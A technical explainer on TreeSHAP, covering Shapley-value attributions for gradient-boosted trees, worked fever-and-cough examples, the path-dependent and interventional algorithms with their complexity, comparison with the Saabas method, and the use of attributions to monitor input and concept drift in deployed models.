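# TreeSHAP: explaining gradient-boosted trees and using the explanations to monitor deployed models

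## Gradient-boosted trees, Shapley values and drift

TreeSHAP is a family of algorithms that explains the predictions of models built from decision trees. For a single prediction, such as one patient's risk score, TreeSHAP gives each input feature (age, temperature, blood pressure) a positive or negative number. The numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Computing exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed how to compute them for trees in polynomial time, and their method became part of XGBoost and LightGBM,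 two widely used libraries for training tree-based models.

Data scientists read attributions, also called SHAP values, one prediction at a time. They also average them over a dataset to see what a model relies on overall, and track them over months to check whether a deployed model still behaves as it did in testing.

### Trees, cover and boosting

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of a data row with a threshold and sends the row left or right. The row ends at a leaf, and the number stored there is the tree's prediction. A node's cover is the number of training rows that reach it.

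Take a clinic whose model gives a patient a risk score of 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The clinic trained the model on 100 patients:

| Symptoms | Training patients | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 40 | 80 |
| Fever only | 10 | 0 |
| Cough only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 |

The tree splits on fever first. The 50 patients without a fever go straight to a leaf with a score of 0, whether or not they cough. The 50 with a fever reach a second split on cough, where 40 go to a leaf with a score of 80 and 10 go to another leaf with a score of 0. The root therefore has a cover of 100, its two children have 50 each, and the two bottom leaves have 40 and 10. The average score is 40 × 80 / 100 = 32. A patient with both symptoms scores 48 points above that, and explaining the prediction means dividing those 48 points between fever and cough. Cough is more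 common among patients with a fever (40 of 50) than among those without one (10 of 50).

Anyone can read a tree this small, but working models add up hundreds or thousands of trees. Gradient boosting, the most common recipe, starts from a constant and adds small trees one at a time. Each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier trees left behind, as AWS's *How the SageMaker AI XGBoost algorithm works* describes it. The finished model is a sum:

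$$F(x) = b + f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_T(x)$$

Here *b* is the starting constant and each *f* is one tree. The word "gradient" refers to a generalisation in which each tree fits the direction in which the chosen measure of error falls fastest. For squared error, that direction is the leftover error. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model of mortality risk with 6,765 trees, each at most four splits deep. A list of the paths a patient takes through all 6,765 trees would be too long to be a useful explanation.

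Boosted trees were the strongest predictors on tabular data for two decades, but tabular foundation models have overtaken them. These models train in advance on synthetic tables and then predict on a new table without further training. On the benchmark TabArena, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) found the best tuned trees more than 300 Elo points (a rating from head-to-head comparisons) behind every size of its own model. The foundation models' lead is less secure on tables of more than 100,000 rows and on groups absent from the training data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) still found conventional models ahead in these cases in June, though Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has since narrowed the gap. Trees remain in production largely because they are fast. In *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), the tree library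 CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds on one ordinary processor core, while foundation models took 151 to 1,275 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

### The margin

A classifier has to produce a probability between 0 and 1, while a sum of leaf values can be any number at all. Boosting libraries therefore treat the sum as the log-odds of the outcome, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and convert it to a probability only at the end:

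$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F(x)}}$$

Practitioners call the unconverted sum the margin. XGBoost's *Prediction* documents the options output_margin, which returns the margin, and pred_contribs, which returns the attributions. For classifiers, the attributions normally add up on the margin scale, so they are in log-odds, not percentage points. An attribution of +1 that raises the margin from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while one that raises the margin from 3 to 4 raises the probability from 95% to 98%.

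Converting the average margin to a probability also generally doesn't give the average probability, because the conversion is nonlinear. For example, two patients with margins of −4 and 0 have probabilities of 1.8% and 50%, which average 25.9%, but their average margin of −2 converts to 11.9%. In *Shap explanation of XGBoost Classifier*, a user on XGBoost's forum asked why the explainer's expected value, once converted to a probability, did not match the share of positive cases in the training data.

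### The Shapley value

Suppose we learn one patient's features one at a time, in some order, and update the expected prediction after each. We credit each feature with the resulting change. The order matters, because a cough adds more to the score once we know about the fever. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging a feature's credit over all possible orders.

To write this down, let *v(S)* be the prediction expected when only the features in the set *S* are known. This is the value function. With *M* features in the full set *N*, the attribution of feature *i* is

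$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what feature *i* adds when the features in *S* are already known. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features, the empty set and the set of both other features each get a weight of 1/3, and the two single-feature sets each get 1/6, so the weights sum to 1. The number of sets doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and colleagues' kidney-disease data have 333 features, which makes more than 10¹⁰⁰ sets.

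The clinic's patient has two features and therefore two possible orders, each with weight one half. Nothing known means the average score, so v(∅) = 32. Everything known means the patient's own score, so v(fever, cough) = 80. The attributions are then

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{fever}) - 32\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[80 - v(\text{cough})\bigr]$$

$$\phi_{\text{cough}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{cough}) - 32\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[80 - v(\text{fever})\bigr]$$

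Adding the two lines cancels v(fever) and v(cough), so the total is 48 whatever their values. Subtracting one line from the other leaves v(fever) − v(cough), so the split depends entirely on those two values.

### Four properties

That the parts always add up is the first of the properties for which people choose Shapley values. Its name is local accuracy:

$$F(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

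where φ₀ is the average prediction. Missingness means that a feature which never changes *v*, whatever else is known, gets an attribution of zero. Consistency concerns a change of model: if the new model makes a feature's added value at least as large as before, for every set *S*, the feature's attribution must not fall. Lundberg and colleagues state a theorem that only the Shapley formula satisfies these three conditions together. Lloyd Shapley's original theorem of 1953 reached the same formula from a slightly different list, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out. That list includes linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.

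An older method, due to Saabas, violates consistency even on a tree with two splits. It follows the patient down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average score there. The 2018 paper compares two such trees. The first is the clinic's model with 25 patients in each of the four symptom groups, so the average is 20. The average goes from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Now suppose the model adds 10 points for any patient who coughs. Training puts cough at the top of the new tree, because it now matters more. The averages along the path become 25, 50 and 90, so fever gets 40 and cough gets 25, down from 40 even though the model depends on cough more.

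Shapley values do not have this fault. In the first model each symptom gets 30. In the second, v(∅) is 25, v(cough) is 50, v(fever) is 45 and v(fever, cough) is 90, which gives cough ½(25) + ½(45) = 35 and fever ½(20) + ½(40) = 30. The position of the split no longer affects the result. Lundberg, Erion and Lee also showed the first tree to 34 people from Amazon's crowd-work site and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between the symptoms. The even split was the most common answer, but so few people judging one symmetrical tree is weak evidence about explanations in general.

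Linearity gives the same result more directly. The second model is the first plus an extra tree that outputs 10 for a cough and 0 otherwise. The extra tree's average output is 5, so its attributions for a coughing patient are 5 for cough and 0 for fever. Adding these to the first model's attributions of 30 each gives 35 for cough and 30 for fever.

As long as *v(S)* is an average of the model's output, the value function of a sum of trees is the sum of the trees' value functions, and the starting constant *b* cancels out of every difference. TreeSHAP depends on this property, which lets it explain each tree separately and add up the results. The problem for each tree is small because a tree of depth four has at most four splits on any path, even if the table has hundreds of columns. The margin is preferred to the probability because the margin is a sum of trees and the probability is not,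 so attributions computed tree by tree do not add up to a probability. Lundberg and colleagues found no simple way to correct Shapley values for the conversion from margin to probability, and they wrote a separate algorithm for cases that need it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The formula divides a total among the features, but it takes as given *v*, which specifies what the model would predict with some features unknown. A tree has no built-in way to make that prediction, because every split needs a value to test.

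Suppose the clinic knows that a patient coughs but nobody has taken the patient's temperature. Among the 50 training patients with a cough, 40 have a fever, so their average score is 64, which is one possible value for v(cough). Alternatively, the clinic could hold the cough fixed and draw the missing fever status from all 100 patients, half of whom have a fever, which gives 40. Only the first calculation uses the fact that the symptoms tend to occur together. The theorem guarantees a unique division for each choice of *v*, including these two, but does not determine which *v* to use. Sarpong and Commey regard that choice as often the most consequential in the whole procedure.

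The two main versions of TreeSHAP differ in their choice of *v*. For unknown features, path-dependent TreeSHAP averages a tree's branches in proportion to their cover, while interventional TreeSHAP fills in values from a set of reference rows. Each computes exact Shapley values for its own *v*, so the two can give different values for the same prediction.

### One prediction or the whole model

These attributions are all local, meaning that each applies to a single row. A patient with a cough and a patient without one get different attributions from the same model. A global explanation gives each feature one importance for the whole model. With TreeSHAP, this is usually the average of the feature's absolute attributions over a dataset, which can hide effects that are large but rare. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found features with low global importance that mattered a great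 deal for a few people, mostly those with a medical measurement far outside the normal range.

### Drift, and outcomes that arrive late

A model learns from one period's data and makes predictions in a later period. In between, the distribution of the features, P(x), can change (input drift), and so can the relation between features and outcome, P(y | x) (concept drift).

In the clinic, a flu season causes input drift. If 60 of every 100 patients now have both symptoms, up from 40, the average score rises from 32 to 48. The model may be as accurate as before, because patients with a given set of symptoms still face the same risk. A new treatment that halves the risk for patients with both symptoms causes concept drift. The mix of patients stays the same and the model still scores 40 of every 100 at 80, but those scores are now twice as high as they should be.

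Both kinds of drift happen in real data. Lundberg and colleagues built a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take and ran it on three years of later records. A temporary configuration fault in the medical-record system had corrupted the entry for general anaesthesia in some procedures, which is a change in the inputs. New technology and staffing had also changed how long it took to perform the procedure for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, so the same entry for that condition now went with a different duration. Lundberg and colleagues call this "feature drift", but by the definitions above it is concept drift.

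They could find both faults because a procedure's duration is recorded the same day. Other outcomes take far longer to learn. The kidney model predicts whether a patient will reach the last stage of the disease within four years of a visit, so the clinic cannot confirm a "no" until the four years are up. The outcomes known after the first year are also unrepresentative, because they come only from patients who deteriorated fastest or died of something else. The mortality data come from people whom doctors examined between 1971 and 1974 and researchers followed until 1992.

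Some outcomes are never observed, often because someone acted on the prediction. A bank that rejects a loan application does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. A hospital that immediately treats a high-risk patient does not learn what would have happened without treatment. The model's error cannot be measured in these cases, so monitoring has to rely on the inputs, the scores and quantities computed from them, such as attributions.

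## How path-dependent TreeSHAP computes exact values

Path-dependent TreeSHAP averages branches by cover, so it needs only the tree and the cover of its nodes. Lundberg and colleagues first define *v(S)* with a slow recursion, then give a fast algorithm that produces the same attributions without running the recursion for every set of features.

### The slow recursion

The recursion (Algorithm 1 in their paper) starts at the root. At a leaf, it returns the leaf's value. At a split on a feature in *S*, it follows only the child that the patient's value leads to. At a split on any other feature, it evaluates both children and returns the average of their results, weighted by cover. The value returned at the root is *v(S)*.

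For the clinic patient with both symptoms, this gives four values:

| Known features | Calculation | *v(S)* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0) + 0.5 × 0 | 32 |
| Fever | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0 | 64 |
| Cough | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 | 40 |
| Fever and cough | 80 | 80 |

Fever therefore gets ½(64 − 32) + ½(80 − 40) = 36, and cough gets ½(40 − 32) + ½(80 − 64) = 12. Together they add up to the 48-point difference between the patient's score and the average.

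Lundberg and colleagues describe this *v(S)* as the expected score conditional on the features in *S*, but the recursion only estimates that quantity. When *S* contains only cough, the recursion gives 40, but the 50 training patients with a cough have an average score of 64. The recursion reaches the fever split before the cough split and, because fever is not in *S*, weights the fever branch by its share of all patients, 50/100. Among patients with a cough, that share is 40/50. The error depends on the order of the tree's splits.

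One run of the recursion takes time proportional to the number of leaves, *L*, because it has to visit every node when no feature values are known. An ensemble has *T* trees, *M* features have 2^*M* possible sets, and the Shapley formula sums over those sets for each feature. The total running time is therefore O(*TLM*2^*M*), where O gives the rate of growth without constant factors. The 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues gives O(*TL*2^*M*) instead. The extra factor of *M* disappears if a program stores each *v(S)* and reuses it for every feature.

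The 2^*M* factor dominates the running time. With 1,000 trees of depth ten, each with up to 1,024 leaves, and only 20 features, explaining one patient's prediction takes about a trillion leaf visits. With 100 features there are more than 10³⁰ sets, too many to evaluate.

### One leaf at a time

The fast algorithm rearranges the sum to compute each leaf's contribution for all sets of features together, whereas the recursion works through all the leaves for one set at a time.

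For a given set *S*, the recursion in effect multiplies each leaf's value by one factor for every split on the path to that leaf. If the split is on a known feature, the factor is 1 when the patient's value leads towards the leaf and 0 when it leads away. If the split is on an unknown feature, the factor is the fraction of the node's training rows that go towards the leaf. So each feature on the path needs just two numbers:

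- The zero fraction *z* applies when the feature is not in *S*. It is the fraction of training rows that take the path's branch at the splits on that feature.
- The one fraction *o* applies when the feature is in *S*. It is 1 if the patient's own value takes the path's branch and 0 otherwise.

The clinic tree has three leaves, and for the patient with both symptoms the numbers are as follows:

| Leaf | Value | Fever *z* | Fever *o* | Cough *z* | Cough *o* |
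|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fever, no cough | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| No fever | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |

Write *u_k* for the value of leaf *k* and *D_k* for the features on its path. Then

$$v(S) = \sum_{k} u_k \prod_{j \in D_k \cap S} o_{kj} \prod_{j \in D_k \setminus S} z_{kj}$$

The Shapley formula needs the change in *v* when feature *i* joins *S*. For a single leaf, only one factor in the product changes, from *z* to *o*, and all the others stay as they were. The difference *o* − *z* therefore comes out as a common factor, and the attribution becomes a sum over leaves:

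$$\phi_i = \sum_{k:\, i \in D_k} w_{ki}\,(o_{ki} - z_{ki})\,u_k$$

Here *w* collects everything that does not involve feature *i*. It is the sum, over all sets of the other features on the path, of the set's Shapley weight times the product of its *o* and *z* factors:

$$w_{ki} = \sum_{S \subseteq D_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \prod_{j \in S} o_{kj} \prod_{j \in D_k \setminus (S \cup \{i\})} z_{kj}$$

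with *d* the number of distinct features on the path.

The original formula had *M* in the weights and ran over sets of all *M* features. Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, proves that the replacement is legitimate. Take a feature *l* that is not on the path to the leaf. Adding *l* to a set *S* changes nothing at this leaf, so the sets with and without *l* come in pairs that share the same difference. The weights of each pair add up to

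$$\frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!} + \frac{(s+1)!\,(M-s-2)!}{M!} = \frac{s!\,(M-s-2)!}{(M-1)!}$$

where *s* is the size of *S*. The right-hand side is the ordinary Shapley weight for *M* − 1 features, so *l* has dropped out. Repeating the step removes every feature that is not on the path. In terms of random orders, deleting an irrelevant feature from a shuffled list leaves the others in a random order.

For the clinic patient, only the leaf with a value of 80 contributes. Two features lie on its path, so each of the two possible sets of "other features" has a weight of one half. For fever, the other feature is cough, and *w* = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1 = 0.9. For cough, the other feature is fever, and *w* = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75. The contributions are

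$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 80 = 36$$

$$\phi_{\text{cough}} = 0.75 \times (1 - 0.8) \times 80 = 12$$

These are the same values that the slow recursion gave.

Leaves that a patient never reaches can contribute too. A patient with a fever but no cough has a score of 0. The leaf for both symptoms now has *o* = 0 for cough. Fever gets ½(0.8 + 0) × (1 − 0.5) × 80 = 16, and cough gets ½(0.5 + 1) × (0 − 0.8) × 80 = −48. The total is −32, which is the patient's score of 0 minus the average score of 32. The absence of a cough lowers this patient's score because the average includes the patients who reached that leaf.

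### Why the algorithm has to track subset sizes

Even without the irrelevant features, a path with *d* features has 2^*d* sets, so the formula is exponential in the depth of the tree. The fast algorithm groups the sets by size instead of listing them. Because the Shapley weight depends only on a set's size, all sets of the same size can share one running total. The path then needs *d* + 1 totals instead of 2^*d* separate products.

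A single total for all the sets would lose information needed for the weights. For example, two leaves in different trees might each have three features on their paths, and a patient's values might lead to both leaves, so that every *o* is 1. We want to compute *w* for one feature on each path. The other two features have zero fractions of 0.5 and 0.5 at the first leaf, and 0.25 and 0.8 at the second.

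| Zero fractions of the other two features | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Plain total | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.583 |
| 0.25 and 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.575 |

The plain totals are both 2.25, but the correct weights (1/3 for size 0, 1/6 for each set of size 1 and 1/3 for size 2) give different values of *w*. The total alone therefore can't determine *w*.

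### EXTEND and UNWIND

The fast algorithm (Algorithm 2 in the paper) walks down the tree once and carries a list with it. For every distinct feature on the path so far, the list holds the feature's name, its *z* and its *o*. Alongside these it holds one weight for each possible set size. The walk goes as follows:

1. On arriving at a node, add the split just passed to the list with a procedure named EXTEND.
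2. If the node is a leaf, take each feature on the list in turn, remove it temporarily with a procedure named UNWIND, and add up the remaining weights to get *w*. Then add *w*(*o* − *z*) times the leaf's value to that feature's attribution.
3. If the node is a split, find the "hot" child, which the patient would enter, and the "cold" child, which the patient would not. Both receive their own cover fraction as *z*. The hot child receives *o* = 1 and the cold child *o* = 0.
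4. Continue into both children.

EXTEND works because a set has only two ways to treat a new feature. If the set leaves the feature out, its size stays the same and its product gains a factor of *z*. If the set takes the feature in, its size grows by one and its product gains a factor of *o*. Suppose the new feature is the *d*-th on the path, and let *a_s* be the old weight for size *s* and *b_s* the new one. Then

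$$b_s = \frac{d-s}{d+1}\, z\, a_s + \frac{s}{d+1}\, o\, a_{s-1}$$

The two fractions convert the Shapley weights from one path length to the next. After *d* features, the weight for size *s* equals *s*!(*d* − *s*)!/(*d* + 1)! times the sum of the products for all sets of that size. This factor is the Shapley weight for *d* + 1 features, one more than the path has. Because of the extra feature, once UNWIND has removed feature *i*, the weights for the remaining *d* − 1 features are exactly those that the formula for *w* requires.

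The list begins with a dummy entry for the root, whose weight is 1. For the clinic patient, the walk to the leaf for both symptoms produces these weights:

| Step | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | – | – | |
| EXTEND with fever (*z* = 0.5, *o* = 1) | 0.250 | 0.500 | – | |
| EXTEND with cough (*z* = 0.8, *o* = 1) | 0.133 | 0.217 | 0.333 | |
| At the leaf, UNWIND fever | 0.400 | 0.500 | – | 0.900 |
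| At the leaf, UNWIND cough instead | 0.250 | 0.500 | – | 0.750 |

The sums in the last column are the values of *w* worked out directly above.

UNWIND solves the EXTEND equation backwards, starting from the largest size. In the clinic's case, a set of size 2 must contain fever, so its weight of 0.333 can only be the old weight for size 1 multiplied by 2/3 and by fever's *o* of 1. The old weight for size 1 was therefore 0.5. It contributed 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.083 to the 0.217 now at size 1. The remaining 0.133 is the old weight for size 0 multiplied by 1/3, so that old weight was 0.4. When a feature has *o* = 0, no set containing it reaches the leaf, and UNWIND only has to divide each weight by *z* and the fraction next to *z* in the equation.

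The order of the EXTEND steps does not affect the result. Adding cough first and fever second would give the same three numbers at the leaf. UNWIND can therefore remove any feature on the path as if it were the last one added. If the order mattered, the algorithm would have to rebuild the list for each feature at each leaf.

The EXTEND procedure printed in the 2019 paper contains an error. It divides by the length of the list before the new entry is added, but the correct divisor is one larger. On the clinic tree, the printed version gives the empty set a weight of 0 after the first split instead of 0.25. The printed UNWIND uses the correct divisor, so it does not reverse the printed EXTEND. The documentation for the Python library SHAP includes a readable version of the algorithm with the correct fractions.

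### When a feature repeats on a path

Trees often split on the same numeric feature more than once. Suppose a tree first separates the 50 of 100 patients with a temperature above 38°C, then the 10 of those 50 with a temperature above 39.5°C. The Shapley formula treats temperature as a single feature, either known or unknown. If the algorithm gave the two splits separate entries, it would include sets in which we know whether the temperature exceeds 38°C but not whether it exceeds 39.5°C.

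When the walk reaches a split on a feature that is already on the list, it reads the old *z* and *o*, removes the entry with UNWIND, and adds a combined entry with EXTEND. The combined *z* is the product of the two cover fractions. The combined *o* is 1 only if the patient's value takes the path's branch at both splits. For the leaf above 39.5°C, *z* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For the leaf between 38°C and 39.5°C, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A patient at 39°C has *o* = 0 for the first leaf and *o* = 1 for the second. Since the two splits share one entry, *d* counts distinct features and can be smaller than the depth of the leaf.

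### What the algorithm costs

Let *D* be the greatest depth of any tree. The list never has more than *D* features, so one call to EXTEND or UNWIND takes O(*D*) steps. An internal node needs at most one of each. A leaf needs one UNWIND for every feature on its path, so it takes O(*D*²) steps. A tree with *L* leaves has only *L* − 1 splits, so the leaves determine the bound for the tree, which is O(*LD*²). Because attributions add up over trees, an ensemble of *T* trees with at most *L* leaves each takes O(*TLD*²) steps.

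The running time no longer depends on the number of features *M*. For the same trees, a table with 300 columns takes no longer to explain than one with 30, apart from the trivial work of writing out more zeros. For 1,000 trees of depth ten, the bound is about 100 million steps per prediction. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that an XGBoost model of this size with 100 input features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

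The running time depends on the shape of the trees as well as their size. A balanced tree has a depth of log₂ *L*, so the bound becomes O(*TL* log² *L*). With 16 leaves, *LD*² is 256 for a balanced tree of depth 4 and 3,600 for a single chain of splits of depth 15. Gradient boosting usually limits tree depth, which helps keep the running time low.

The algorithm needs O(*D*² + *M*) memory. The *M* term is for the attributions. The *D*² term is for copies of the list, which the program keeps for every level it has descended because the walk splits in two at each node and both branches need the list as it stood at the parent. Each copy is one entry longer than the last, so their lengths add up to roughly half of *D*². SHAP's readable version reserves 21 places in each of its arrays for a tree of depth four. According to SHAP's documentation, XGBoost's built-in TreeSHAP took 0.14 seconds to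 explain 1,000 rows of California housing data with 1,000 trees of depth four. Later algorithms, including Yang's, reduce the work further.

### The Saabas method and its single order

Before TreeSHAP, the usual way to explain one prediction of a tree ensemble was the Saabas method, which credits each split on the patient's path with the change in the average score. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noted that XGBoost was the only main tree package with a built-in method for explaining single predictions, and that it used the Saabas method.

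On the clinic tree, the average goes from 32 to 64 at the fever split and from 64 to 80 at the cough split, so the Saabas method gives fever 32 and cough 16. These credits are for the order with fever first. With cough first, cough gets 40 − 32 = 8 and fever gets 80 − 40 = 40. TreeSHAP averages the two orders, giving fever 36 and cough 12. Both methods divide the same 48 points using the same cover-weighted averages. They differ only in that the Saabas method uses just the order in which the tree splits.

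The effect grows with the depth of the tree. Suppose a model gives a score of 80 to patients who have all four of the symptoms it checks and 0 to everyone else. The symptoms are independent, and each is present in half of the patients. The average score is 5, and for a patient with all four symptoms it doubles at each split, to 10, 20, 40 and then 80. The Saabas method therefore credits the symptoms with 5, 10, 20 and 40 points, although the model treats them identically and the Shapley value of each is 18.75. Lundberg and colleagues point out that tree-building algorithms choose the most useful split first, so the features near the root, which get the least credit, are likely to be the most important.

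The same mechanism explains why the Saabas credit for cough falls in the second fever-and-cough model, which adds 10 points for a cough: training moves cough to the top of the tree. The leaf formula shows how TreeSHAP reaches its own answer for that tree. Every cover fraction is 0.5, and the patient has both symptoms:

| Leaf | Value | Contribution to cough | Contribution to fever |
|---|---|---|---|
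| Cough and fever | 90 | 0.75 × 0.5 × 90 = 33.75 | 0.75 × 0.5 × 90 = 33.75 |
| Cough, no fever | 10 | 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.25 | 0.75 × (−0.5) × 10 = −3.75 |
| No cough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 35 | 30 |

The whole difference between the two symptoms' SHAP values comes from the second leaf, which has a value of only 10 and which the patient never reaches.

Lundberg and colleagues prove that Saabas values equal SHAP values when all features are binary and the ensemble consists of infinitely many fully grown trees that choose their splits at random. Every path then contains all the features in a random order, so averaging over the trees is the same as averaging over the orders. Boosted trees are far from this limit because they are shallow and finite in number, and because they choose their splits greedily, which makes some orders much more common than others.

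SHAP values also did better in practical comparisons, though these are narrower than the theory. Lundberg and Lee trained an XGBoost model on 200 measures of gene activity to predict the cognitive scores of 518 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They grouped the participants by their attributions and measured how much of the variation in scores the groups explained. Grouping by the raw gene data did no better than chance. Grouping by Saabas values did significantly better, and grouping by SHAP values did better again. In the 2018 paper, SHAP values also gave the better groups on census data about income.

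Another experiment in that paper tested whether an attribution method finds the feature that matters most. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on 11,712 tweets about airlines to predict how positive each one was, using 1,686 word counts as features. For each of 2,928 other tweets, they took the feature that a method ranked as most negative and replaced its value with the value from a random training tweet. If the method chose the feature well, this should raise the predicted sentiment. SHAP values produced the largest total rise of the five methods tested. The test assumes that replacing a word count with one from an unrelated tweet is a fair way to treat that count as unknown.

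### Exactness, sampling and interaction values

TreeSHAP's exactness has been proved and also checked directly. Lundberg and colleagues generated thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features, few enough for brute force to be feasible, and compared TreeSHAP's output with the brute-force results. With 14 features there are 16,384 sets, and each comparison covers all of them. The check rules out most programming errors. But both calculations take *v(S)* from the same recursion, so their agreement doesn't show whether *v(S)* is close to the true conditional expectation.

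The main alternatives to an exact algorithm are sampling methods, which work for any model. They evaluate the model on randomly chosen feature sets and estimate the Shapley values from the results, so two runs on the same patient can give different answers. Reducing that random error takes more evaluations. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues describe such general-purpose methods as significantly slower than tree-specific methods.

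The same paper extends TreeSHAP to interaction values for pairs of features, which separate the joint effect of two features from the effect of each alone. For the clinic patient, the joint effect is 80 − 64 − 40 + 32 = 8 points. The method assigns 4 of these points to each symptom and leaves main effects of 32 for fever and 8 for cough, so the four numbers again add up to 48. A table with 333 features has 55,278 pairs, and a sampling method has to estimate each one precisely enough to distinguish a small interaction from none.

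TreeSHAP computes interaction values for all pairs of features by repeating its ordinary calculation. It runs twice for each feature *j*, once with *j* fixed as known and once with *j* fixed as unknown. The interaction value of feature *i* with *j* is half the difference between the two attributions of *i*. In the clinic example, fever's attribution is 40 when cough is known and 32 when it is unknown, so its interaction value with cough is 4. The running time rises to O(*TMLD*²), so it again depends on the number of features *M*, but only linearly.

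## How interventional TreeSHAP uses reference data

Interventional TreeSHAP fills in unknown features from real rows of reference data, so it does not use cover. Lundberg and colleagues published the method in 2019 as Algorithm 3 of their paper, under the name Independent Tree SHAP. They described the steps but did not give a full proof. Laberge and Pequignot supplied one in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022).

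### The one-reference game

Start with one row to explain, *x*, and a single reference row, *z*. For any set *S* of known features, build a hybrid row that takes the features in *S* from *x* and all the others from *z*. The value function is the model's output for the hybrid:

$$v_z(S) = F(x_S, z_{N \setminus S})$$

The hybrid has a value for every feature, so each tree sends it to exactly one leaf, with no branches to average. It equals the reference row when no features are known and the explained row when all of them are. The attributions therefore add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*z*), the difference between the model's predictions for those two rows. Laberge and Pequignot give the example of asking why a model assigns person A a higher risk of stroke than person B.

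Suppose the clinic compares its patient, who has both symptoms, to a patient with neither. The hybrids with nothing known, only fever known and only cough known all score 0, and the hybrid with both known scores 80. Each symptom's SHAP value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 80 = 40.

With *R* reference rows, the value function is the average over all of them:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} F(x_S, z^{(r)}_{N \setminus S})$$

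By linearity, the final attributions are the averages of the *R* separate sets of attributions, and φ₀ is the average prediction for the reference rows. Each reference row supplies all the unknown features together, which preserves any correlation among them. The method doesn't preserve the correlation between known and unknown features, because a hybrid can combine one patient's cough with any reference patient's temperature. It is called interventional because it sets a feature's value without regard to the values of the others.

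### One walk for each pair of rows

Scoring every hybrid would take 2^*M* evaluations for each reference row. Algorithm 3 instead walks down each tree once for each pair of rows and visits only the leaves that some hybrid can reach. At every split it checks which child *x* would enter and which child *z* would enter:

- If both rows enter the same child, so does every hybrid, and the walk follows that child alone.
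- If the rows part on a feature for the first time, the walk follows both children. Below the child that *x* enters, the hybrid's value for this feature comes from *x*. Below the other child, it comes from *z*.
- If the rows part on a feature that has already parted them higher up, the walk follows only the row that supplied the feature there.

The last rule applies when a tree splits more than once on the same feature, as in the earlier tree with temperature splits at 38°C and 39.5°C. Suppose the explained patient has a temperature of 39.8°C and the reference patient has 37.2°C. A hybrid that passes the 38°C split on the higher side must have the explained patient's temperature, so it also goes above 39.5°C. No hybrid reaches the leaf for temperatures between 38°C and 39.5°C, because each hybrid has one of the two patients' temperatures.

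The walk tracks *V*, the number of distinct features on which the explained row and the reference row have taken different branches so far, and *U*, the number of those features whose values come from the explained row. The other *V* − *U* features take their values from the reference row.

### The two leaf weights

A hybrid input takes the features in a set *S* from *x* and the rest from the reference *z*. For a given leaf, let *V* be the number of features on its path for which exactly one of *x* and *z* satisfies the splits, and let *U* be the number of those for which *x* does. A hybrid reaches the leaf only if it takes those *U* features from *x* and the other *V* − *U* from *z*. Adding one more feature to *S* therefore changes whether the hybrid reaches the leaf for very few sets *S*.

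Take a feature that comes from *x* on the way to a leaf with value *u*. Learning it brings the hybrid to the leaf only if the other *U* − 1 features from *x* are already known and none of the *V* − *U* features from *z* are. In that case the leaf's contribution to the score rises from 0 to *u*. The Shapley weight of this one set gives the feature

$$+\frac{(U-1)!\,(V-U)!}{V!}\,u$$

Now take a feature that comes from *z*. Learning it replaces the reference value with the explained row's value, which sends the hybrid somewhere else. The leaf loses the hybrid only if all *U* features from *x* are known and no other feature from *z* is, so this feature gets

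$$-\frac{U!\,(V-U-1)!}{V!}\,u$$

A feature gets no attribution from a leaf, and does not count towards *V*, if the two rows never fall on different sides of a split on that feature along the path to the leaf. Either the path does not test the feature, or both rows fall on the same side of every threshold, as temperatures of 38.4°C and 39.1°C do at a split at 38°C. Swapping one row's value for the other's can't change whether the hybrid reaches the leaf, so the feature adds zero to every set. It drops out of the Shapley weights by the same pairing of sets that removes off-path features from the path-dependent formula.

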